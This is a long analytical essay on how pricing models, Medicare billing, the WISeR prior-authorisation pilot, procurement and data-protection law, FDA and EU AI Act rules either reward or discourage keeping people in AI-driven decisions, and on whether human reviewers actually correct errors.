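Vendors have traditionally charged for business software by the human user, which gives buyers a reason to have fewer people. G2's *Fin Pricing Overview* lists Intercom's help desk at $29 per user per month, and an AI assistant for human agents at another $35. A reviewer who needs both adds $768 a year to the firm's bill, which is too little to matter if her margin is $10,000. But employees often use many programs. If her licences came to $11,000 a year and an unattended system needed none of them, their cost would exceed her margin and give the firm a reason to remove her.

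Vendors have a strong reason to change this arrangement, because an AI agent with one login could replace a whole team of paying users. Answering all 10,000 conversations by hand would cost the shop $60,000 a month, enough for 15 employees at $4,000 each. Intercom would earn $435 from those employees' help-desk licences, compared with $6,633 from Fin's resolutions. Traynor describes the change as Intercom cannibalising its own per-user business.

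Other vendors charge for agents in ways that depend less on whether a person helps. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation and in 2025 added a price of 10 cents per action. A vendor that charges per conversation earns the same whether its agent succeeds, fails, or passes the customer to an employee. It therefore has no direct reason to keep customers from reaching an employee when the agent can't help them, but it also has less reason to make the agent good.

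*Outcome-based support pricing threatens Intercom*, from the investment research firm Sacra, observes that buyers want to be billed for resolved requests, not for "the number of humans left supervising the system". Sacra's *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams* goes further, arguing that Intercom now gains when its customers employ fewer support staff. That fairly describes the vendor's incentive, but cheap automation would shrink those teams under per-user pricing too. If a vendor dropped its per-user fees and charged only for AI work, each remaining employee would even become cheaper to keep.

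### What Medicare pays when software makes the diagnosis

Medicare pays doctors and clinics by billing code, and the code for retinal photographs depends on who interprets them. The rates below come from Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026).

| Who interprets the images | Code | National rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at another site | 92227 | $18.70 |
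| A doctor at another site | 92228 | $30.39 |
| Software alone | 92229 | $46.76 |

The clinic therefore receives $16.37 more for the software's diagnosis than for the doctor's. This may change which one it uses, depending on what each costs. If the software company charges $25 per patient and the doctor charges $15, the clinic keeps $21.76 with the software and $15.39 with the doctor. If the clinic were paid the same for both diagnoses, it would keep $10 more by using the doctor. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare for the autonomous code. PayerPrice lists national averages between about $52 and $102 for four major payers.

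Medicare arrived at its price for autonomous diagnostic software by adapting its existing fee system, not by setting out to reward autonomy. Medicare's fees for doctors' services cover the doctor's work, the practice's expenses and liability insurance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Software that makes a diagnosis alone involves almost no work by a doctor, so the usual method would pay very little for it. In its rules for 2021, Medicare refused to count a recommended $25 software fee as a direct expense and left its regional contractors to set the price. A year later, it set a national rate by using the value of an existing billing code, 92325, which covers modifying a contact lens.

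The higher rate may also pay for examinations that no doctor would otherwise have done. People with diabetes need regular eye checks, and a family doctor without autonomous software often has to refer them to a specialist. AEYE Health, which sells such software, tells clinics that fewer than 20% of patients complete a referral. That is a vendor's figure, but if many patients do skip the appointment, much of the spending on code 92229 pays for extra examinations rather than ones a doctor would have done.

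Separate payment is harder to get for software that helps a doctor. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI in billing codes, classifies medical AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Assistive software might mark a suspicious spot for a radiologist, while augmentative software might measure it. AAPC, an association for medical billing staff, describes a new augmentative code for software that estimates cardiac risk from the fat around blood vessels. A clinic can bill the code only with a doctor's interpretation and report. Medicare once paid extra for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, but since 2017 it has included the software in the price of the mammogram.

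Checking an autonomous diagnosis earns the clinic nothing either. Corcoran Consulting Group notes that clinics generally can't bill for both the software and a doctor's interpretation for the same patient on the same day. A clinic that had a doctor check every software result would still receive $46.76 and would have to pay the doctor out of it. Here *T* is zero, because the fee is the same with or without the check, but the check pays for itself only if it prevents enough losses to the clinic. Most of the harm from a missed eye disease would fall on the patient.

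Medicare may start to treat the two kinds of software more similarly. In July 2026 it proposed putting 36 hospital outpatient codes into a new category, "Software as a Medical Service", with separate payments. According to Wilson Sonsini, the category covers any software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis, so a product would not have to replace the doctor to qualify. For doctors' fees outside hospitals, the proposal mainly changes terminology and asks for ideas.

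### A share of the savings from refused treatment

In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot in which private companies use AI to decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers services the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. It operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

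The companies earn money when they refuse. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by the agency that runs Medicare, the payment for a refused request starts from the average cost of the treatment in the region:

payment = average cost after a discount × payment rate × quality adjustment.

A company earns nothing for approving a request. For refusing one, it receives at most one payment per patient for each service, and it loses that payment if the doctor successfully resubmits the request or wins an appeal. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, a requirement some state laws also place on private insurers, but software can approve a request alone.

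The agency argues that this does not reward refusing care. As DLA Piper (2026) summarises its position, the companies' incentive is to decide correctly the first time, since they bear the cost of handling every resubmission. Some invented numbers show when that holds. Suppose a refusal earns $100, a clinician's review costs $25, and a doctor who contests a mistaken refusal always wins after a second $25 review. If doctors contest a share *p* of mistaken refusals, the company's average profit on each is

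100 × (1 − *p*) − 25 − 25 × *p* = 75 − 125 × *p*.

Mistaken refusals are profitable on average unless doctors contest more than 60% of them. Quality scores change this only slightly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low scores cut payments by only 5–10%. A 10% cut lowers the threshold to about 57%. The agency can also audit the companies, withhold payment or remove them from the programme, and these are stronger deterrents if it uses them.

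The formula does not pay more for leaving out the clinician, so WISeR is not a simple case of an autonomy advantage. But the formula gives the company little reason to value her judgement. If she overturns a refusal that nobody would have contested, the company loses $100, which lowers *V*. The company has to keep her because the law requires a qualified clinician, but it gains if she agrees quickly with the software, so her review can become a token one.

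Medicare's ordinary contractors have no such stake in the outcome of their reviews. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, notes that Medicare pays these contractors according to what the reviews cost.

### What WISeR has done so far

According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections in the first half of 2026 than expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The difference was largest in the first three months and shrank in the next three.

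*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes how the study also checked services that were on the original WISeR list but never became part of the programme. Their use fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere, which was not a significant difference. This makes it less likely that a general decline in medical care in the pilot states explains the study's result. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

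The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the AI, or of paying for refusals, from the effect of requiring approval at all. Human reviewers on a fixed salary might have produced the same drop, because some doctors will avoid a treatment that now involves paperwork.

According to the released records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within three. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the agency sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. The letter to Virtix mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". Some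 of the delay came from a rushed start. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told the agency a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

WISeR could end soon or grow. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it in June, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that kept it running. That law expires on December 11, and the Democrats take control of Congress in January. Their House health-care task force recommended ending the programme. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and a 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment and air ambulances as possible additions.

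### Buying hours or buying results

Governments buy much of their contractors' work by the hour, which rewards contractors for keeping people on the job. Suppose an agency pays a contractor $60 an hour to process 10,000 applications, and each takes 20 minutes. The contractor receives $200,000. If software cuts the time to two minutes, the contractor's income falls to $20,000, so it has a strong incentive not to use the software. US procurement rules state that such contracts give contractors no profit incentive to use labour efficiently. Many of these contracts also require workers to have certain degrees and years of experience, which software can't have.

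A fixed price of $20 per correctly processed application would also cost the agency $200,000, but the contractor could keep whatever it saved. This favours automation only compared with the hourly contract. The agency pays the same whether or not a clerk checks each application, and if it deducts $500 for every mistake, a clerk who prevents enough mistakes is worth employing. The contractor earns a bonus for removing her only if the contract provides one. Call centres, for example, measure a "containment rate", the share of calls that software finishes without an employee. A bonus for a high containment rate rewards removing people, whereas a bonus for solving the caller's problem the first time is the same whether software or an employee solves it.

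Wage rules can favor software even when a contract pays the same for results whether people or software produce them. The US Service Contract Act of 1965 requires federal contractors to pay cleaners, guards, clerks and similar workers at least the local prevailing wage and benefits. It covers contracts whose main purpose is to provide services through such employees. A contractor owes nothing under the act for work that software does. If the act raises the cost of a clerk from $21 to $27 an hour, *T* is $12,000 over a 2,000-hour year, enough to remove a reviewer whose margin is $10,000.

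The reward may disappear once software does most of the work. A vendor whose system processes nearly every application while two clerks check a sample could argue that its contract is no longer mainly for services provided by employees. It could then pay those clerks the market wage. The act also excludes professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it does not discourage a contractor from having them review an AI's decisions.

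Rules on outsourcing are harder to apply. Since 2009 Congress has blocked US agencies from starting the competitions they must normally hold before moving federal employees' work to a contractor. An agency that buys a program and has its own staff run it is probably just buying a tool. If a vendor runs the program and delivers finished decisions, that looks much more like outsourcing, although the employees lose the same work either way. Hanson reports that GAO concluded WISeR's founding notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, though the case was about whether the agency should have sent the notice to Congress.

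British law protects the staff more directly. When a council moves its call centre from one contractor to another, the employees normally transfer with their existing pay and conditions. A new contractor that planned to answer the calls with AI could therefore inherit the staff and owe them redundancy pay. But the rule applies only if the activities remain fundamentally the same, and a tribunal might have to decide whether they do when AI answers the calls.

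### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor can also try to keep people involved by limiting how buyers use its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the AI developer Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

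Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be essential for defence. He also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The company regards the designation as punishment for making these arguments.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore let the military relax its policy later without asking Anthropic.

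In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

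The dispute shows that a powerful buyer refused a vendor's limits and then penalised the vendor, but not that the Pentagon pays more for weapons without human control. With permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, the military could still keep a person in every decision at no extra cost. One of Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance, would have applied regardless of how many people were involved.

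The Pentagon objected more to the vendor's authority than to the principle of human control. Soon after the talks with Anthropic failed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected this principle in law and policy.

The penalty still gives other developers a reason to leave such limits out of their contracts with the US government. An ordinary company has no comparable power over its suppliers. A hospital that dislikes a vendor's requirement for a doctor's review can negotiate or buy from someone else, but it cannot declare the vendor a security risk.

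## Rules that reward keeping a person, at least in name

A hospital that changes vendors is still bound by the laws on who may practise medicine. If laws like these cover most of the work AI could do, the taxes and liability rules that favour machines matter much less.

### The case that law mostly protects people

In *Human-by-Law*, Rinehart (2026) argues that American law contains a "systemic human privilege" that will limit AI however capable it becomes. Rinehart replies to Mark Zuckerberg that the superintelligent lawyer he imagined for everyone is of little use if a human lawyer still has to file the motion. About a fifth of jobs require formal certification, which software can't obtain. In North Carolina, a federal court upheld a rule under which a drone operator's maps counted as unlicensed surveying.

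Other laws require a person but don't restrict who or what does the rest of the work. US freight trains must carry two crew members, while some European countries allow one. Airliners need a pilot and a copilot even though automation does much of the flying. Company officers must certify regulatory filings, and brokers must supervise their trading algorithms. Rhode Island makes grocery stores keep one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. The cashier comes close to filling what Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" role, which exists mainly to preserve a job.

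Legislatures are adding more of these rules. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions on coverage or payment. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes a surge of such bills since 2025 and shows that they differ widely in what they require of the person. A Virginia law requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A California bill on hiring and firing would require the reviewer to gather her own evidence about the worker. An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks, such as triage and care plans, that AI may not perform at all.

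Rinehart's argument is strong for signing and certifying, but weaker for the work that leads up to them. A licensing law determines who must sign, but not how many people a firm employs or how long each spends on the work. If software drafts the motions that twenty lawyers used to write, the law may protect only the two lawyers needed to sign them. Whether the firm keeps any of the other eighteen depends on what they add, and on the tax and liability rules that make them more expensive than software. Four-fifths of jobs require no licence, so licensing laws don't protect them.

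The insurance laws have a clearer effect because they usually apply only to refusals. Washington now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health benefit, and a 2025 Texas law bans using algorithms to deny benefits. If software can approve a claim on its own but a doctor must confirm a refusal, and the doctor's review costs $25, refusing a $20 claim no longer saves the insurer money. Patients with small claims therefore benefit even if the doctor would have agreed with the software every time.

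With larger claims, much depends on how closely the doctor reviews them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had already flagged the claims as mismatches between a test and a diagnosis. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine care. A law that requires a doctor's signature but sets no standard for the review can leave a process like this almost unchanged.

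### Decisions that are not "solely" automated

Some rules let a firm choose whether to involve a person but reduce its burden if it does. Suppose a lender that decides applications by software alone must spend €60,000 a year explaining its decisions and hearing challenges, but can avoid this by having someone approve each decision. *T*, the autonomy advantage, is then −€60,000. A reviewer who costs €40,000 a year and catches no mistakes still saves the lender €20,000. A more careful team might catch €150,000 of mistakes but cost €250,000. The resulting €100,000 loss is more than the €60,000 saved, so the lender chooses the token human.

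The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

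The firm avoids all this if a person takes a real part in the decision. Thomas Helbing, a German lawyer, writes in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the ban does not apply if someone has the power to change the machine's result on its merits and actually uses that power. The applicant then loses her right to ask for human intervention, because a person has already intervened. Clyde (2021) complained in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies could satisfy the law by setting up review departments whose staff had little power.

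European regulators said in 2018 guidance that a firm cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role largely symbolic because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the outcome.

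Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave a bank a low score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA could say that it only calculated the score, and the bank could say that its own staff made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Adding a bank clerk after the software therefore doesn't avoid the rules on automated decisions if the clerk nearly always follows the score.

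These rulings make a token reviewer a legal risk, but a lender may still benefit from using one for years before anyone challenges the practice. An applicant rarely knows how long anyone spent on her file, and the firm holds the evidence.

The EU may soon reduce that benefit by making automated decisions easier. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a proposal called the Digital Omnibus would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which firms may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By June 2026, member states had reached a compromise on the wider proposal and it was moving to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). If the change passes,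 firms will have less legal reason to keep human reviewers, whether their review is token or real.

Britain has already gone further with a 2025 act that gives firms more freedom to make decisions by software alone, provided they tell people, let them contest the result and offer human intervention on request. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that British guidance also rejects rubber-stamping. A British lender gains less from pretending that a person decided, because it now faces fewer restrictions when it openly leaves the decision to software.

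### Medical software that only advises

In the United States, a professional's involvement can exempt medical software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than make it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

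The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these conditions. The agency issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a revised version on January 29. The guidance isn't binding, but its examples show how small a change can bring a product under regulation.

| FDA does not regulate it, or does not intend to | FDA treats it as a medical device |
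|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for her to revise | Produces the findings from the image itself |
| Gives a doctor a list of suitable cholesterol drugs | Gives treatment recommendations directly to patients |

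The 24-hour limit reflects the agency's worry about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. In an emergency, a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this controversial, since doctors make urgent decisions all the time and the agency supports its concern with a single article from 2004. But the test may be too lenient, because it accounts for the urgency of the patient's condition but not for how busy the doctor is. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time to check the reasoning than an emergency room doctor.

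The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, not on what doctors do with it. A developer that supplies a plain-language account of its data, methods and test results can keep the exemption even if hardly any doctors open that account. The developer also gets the benefit of the exemption, while the hospital pays for the doctor's time.

The 2026 guidance requires less human direction than the 2022 version. That version required software to offer more than one option. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. Choosing from a list gives a doctor more influence than accepting or rejecting a single answer, as the earlier route planner example showed.

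The FDA is considering a scale for generative AI on which risk rises with the software's independence. One of the two scores in its August 18, 2026 discussion paper runs from software that only informs to software that acts entirely on its own, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The discussion paper doesn't change policy, but if regulators added duties at each step, *T* would become more negative as software became more autonomous.

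### The order of work under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Developers must manage risks, write detailed technical documentation and certify that each product complies. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the systems. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

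Adding a reviewer does not remove these duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a person takes part in its decisions. A developer can't take a system out of that category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

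A system can be exempt because of how work is divided between it and a person. The act makes exceptions for software that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or does preparatory work for a person's assessment. Software that turns a recruiter's list of duties and qualifications into a job advertisement may be exempt, but it isn't if it works out the qualifications from a general description. Software that polishes a promotion review written by a manager may also be exempt, but a system that assesses the employee for the manager to approve would probably be high-risk, even though the manager takes part in both cases.

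This exception rewards human direction better than Article 22 does, because the person has to do the substantial work before the software runs. But the exception is narrow. It never covers systems that profile individuals, and a developer that relies on it must still document its reasoning and register the system.

The act's rule on published text is more like Article 22. Since August 2, 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site could therefore have an editor approve each article to avoid a label that might put readers off.

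The European Commission's (2026) final guidelines on transparency, published on July 20, address this exception. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the editor's review must be substantive rather than cursory, and the exception lapses if AI makes a material change after the editor has signed off. Changes made after sign-off are fairly easy to verify from a publisher's editing history. It is harder to verify that a review was substantive, because a record of approval looks much the same whether the editor checked the facts or skimmed the article.

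### A clinic that reads every message

Under American disclosure rules, a firm can comply fully and still reduce human direction. Khan describes bills under which any human review of a healthcare document removes the duty to disclose that AI wrote it, and warns that a cursory review can become "an escape clause". California has had such a rule since 2025. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

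Suppose a nurse answers 120 patient messages a day at four minutes each, which fills eight hours. The clinic then has AI draft the replies, and she reads each draft for 30 seconds before sending it, so the work takes one hour. Because a licensed person has read every reply, none needs a notice, but she no longer decides what most of them say.

The clinic could instead let AI answer the 100 routine messages alone and have the nurse write the 20 difficult ones herself. That takes her 80 minutes and leaves her fully in charge of the messages where her judgement matters most. But the AI's 100 messages must then carry the notice. If patients dislike the notice, the rule favours the first arrangement.

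A reviewer with thirty seconds can catch a glaring mistake but may miss a subtle one. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors answered patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

### The person who takes the blame

If one of the nurse's messages harms a patient, the message will have her name on it. The researcher Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people in the nurse's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, an operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

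One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light showed only that a valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to work out what was wrong. In both cases, more of the blame fell on the people than on a design that had left them badly prepared.

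A human operator can save a developer money even if she never corrects the software's errors. In the earlier hospital example, the software's maker probably paid nothing when a radiologist missed the bleed, but faced an expected cost of $200,000 per injury when its software read the scan alone.

The deployer gains less, because an employer such as a hospital must usually pay for its employee's negligence and can't avoid the damages by blaming her. It gains mainly when the penalty falls on the employee personally, such as a criminal charge or the loss of a licence, or when the public accepts that one careless employee was the problem. A California bill that Khan describes would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, but it would give the system's maker a reason to be careful only if patients could then recover damages from the maker.

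Khan also describes a California bill that would let workers in critical infrastructure overrule an AI model without interference. Before lawmakers amended it, the bill banned performance targets that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Without that ban, an employer could let a worker overrule the model and then mark her down for the time it takes.

The duty to explain decisions may also limit how much people direct the work. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often people shape a computation, the harder its result is to predict and therefore to explain. A firm that expects to justify its decisions to a regulator has some reason to confine its staff to a single choice at the end, where they are easy to blame and have less influence.

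### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

Ben Green, whose count of more than forty oversight policies was cited earlier, concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do what those policies expect of them. He added that the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate while shielding agencies and vendors from blame. If he is right, a rule that rewards human review may be worse than no rule, because it reassures the public without improving decisions.

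Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova that supports part of this. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get help from a statistical model or from human estimates of almost identical accuracy. When they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average, and they were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones.

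The students had no special expertise, and nothing serious depended on their answers. But their result needs no carelessness to explain it. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she changes for the worse. Her review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the 500 mistakes fixes 200. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, she adds 285 new mistakes, and accuracy falls from 95% to about 94.2%. She improves accuracy only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, or more than 99 times as likely if the software is wrong only 1% of the time. A lower ratio is enough to reduce overall harm if the mistakes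 she corrects are sufficiently more serious than those she makes.

Experience and training don't reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the group with unaltered advice. They could ignore the advice, so most of the rules above would have treated each diagnosis as a person's own decision.

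Reviewers can also adopt a system's prejudices. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in about 90% of cases. Taking an unconscious bias test beforehand reduced the effect by 13%. An employer with a biased system could therefore point to a human decision on every applicant and still get mostly the outcomes the system recommended.

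*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to improve results where the person was better alone, and adding a person tended to worsen them where the AI was better alone. As AI improves, a human reviewer will more often be the weaker of the two, at least on tasks with a clear right answer.

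### When review works

Defenders of human review can cite the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Results published in January 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 with standard screening.

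The trial shows that a person can stay in every decision without becoming a token human. The radiologists were specialists doing a task they knew well, and the software directed more of their attention to the images most likely to need it. But the trial compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show what the radiologists added to the software.

The same approach improves the result for the 10,000 decisions. Suppose the software sends the reviewer only the 1,000 cases it is least sure of, and these include 300 of its 500 mistakes. With the same skill as before, she corrects 120 and spoils 21, so accuracy rises to almost 96%. She also has ten times as long for each case. The firm needs only enough staff to review the cases most likely to be wrong, which answers Clyde's objection that a firm with enough staff to review every decision properly wouldn't need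 the software. The reviewer doesn't see the 200 mistakes the software was confident about, so someone also has to check a random sample of the other cases.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, sets out many of the other conditions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a legal standard. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift, have no other tasks while they review, and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Two people should independently check decisions with serious consequences. Employers should rotate staff between tasks and regularly test their judgement without the software.

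The checklist also recommends planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. The results give a court or regulator evidence that a signature alone does not. If a firm plants 100 errors and its reviewers catch 80, it has a direct estimate of *c*. A result of only 10 would show that the firm is paying for token humans.

All of this costs money, and a rule that accepts any reviewer gives the firm no reason to spend it. The EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system needing frequent correction shouldn't be in use. That leaves reviewers with systems that are rarely wrong, where they have the lowest odds of improving the result and their attention is most likely to drift.

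Crootof and colleagues list several reasons besides accuracy to involve a person, such as respecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may want someone to hear her explanation, even if the answer stays the same. An employee who spends an afternoon approving refusals without speaking to any applicants doesn't give her that chance.

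## Whether firms change their systems in response

Finding rules with a positive *T*, or autonomy advantage, is not enough to show that the law systematically pushes people out. Firms have to change what they do because of those rules, and these changes have to outweigh the effects of rules that favour people, such as one that leads a firm to pay someone to approve refusals. The changes must also reduce human direction, meaning people's real power over what AI systems do, and not just the number of people employed.

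Employment and human direction can change by different amounts. Suppose some rules lead firms to remove 400 reviewers who could change decisions, while other rules lead firms to hire 350 reviewers, 300 of whom only click to approve. Employment falls by 50, but the number of people who direct anything falls by 350. If the 400 had only copied figures from one system to another, the number of people who direct anything would have risen by 50.

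Nearly all the studies of firms' responses count jobs or machines, so they give better evidence of whether firms respond than of how much people still direct the work. Most are also about computers and industrial robots, which could do far less of a reviewer's work than today's AI can.

### Tax relief for equipment

Section 179 of the US tax code lets small businesses deduct the full price of equipment and software at once, up to a limit. Congress raised the federal limit from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but only some states raised the limit for their own taxes. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs*, used these differences between states to measure the effect on jobs. They compared firms small enough to claim the relief with larger firms in the same state, because local conditions such as a recession would have affected both.

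In Tuzel and Zhang's 2018 draft, a $250,000 rise in a state's limit led eligible firms to add 1.7% more computers than similar firms. Over the next three years they cut routine jobs, such as bank tellers and tax preparers, by 6%. They almost immediately increased skilled jobs, such as managers and engineers, by about 3.5%. Neither total employment nor employment of drivers and cleaners changed measurably. The relief also covered machines missing from the computer data, which may help explain why routine jobs fell so much when computers rose by only 1.7%. The published version reports the same pattern, with a delay of up to two years before routine jobs fell.

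Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* about a larger tax break, the immediate write-off that began in 2001. They followed manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. The write-off is worth most for equipment that firms would otherwise deduct slowly, so they compared the third of plants that gained most with the rest. Relative to the others, the plants that gained most increased investment by 15.8%. By 2011 they had also increased employment by 9.5%, and employment of production workers by 11.5%.

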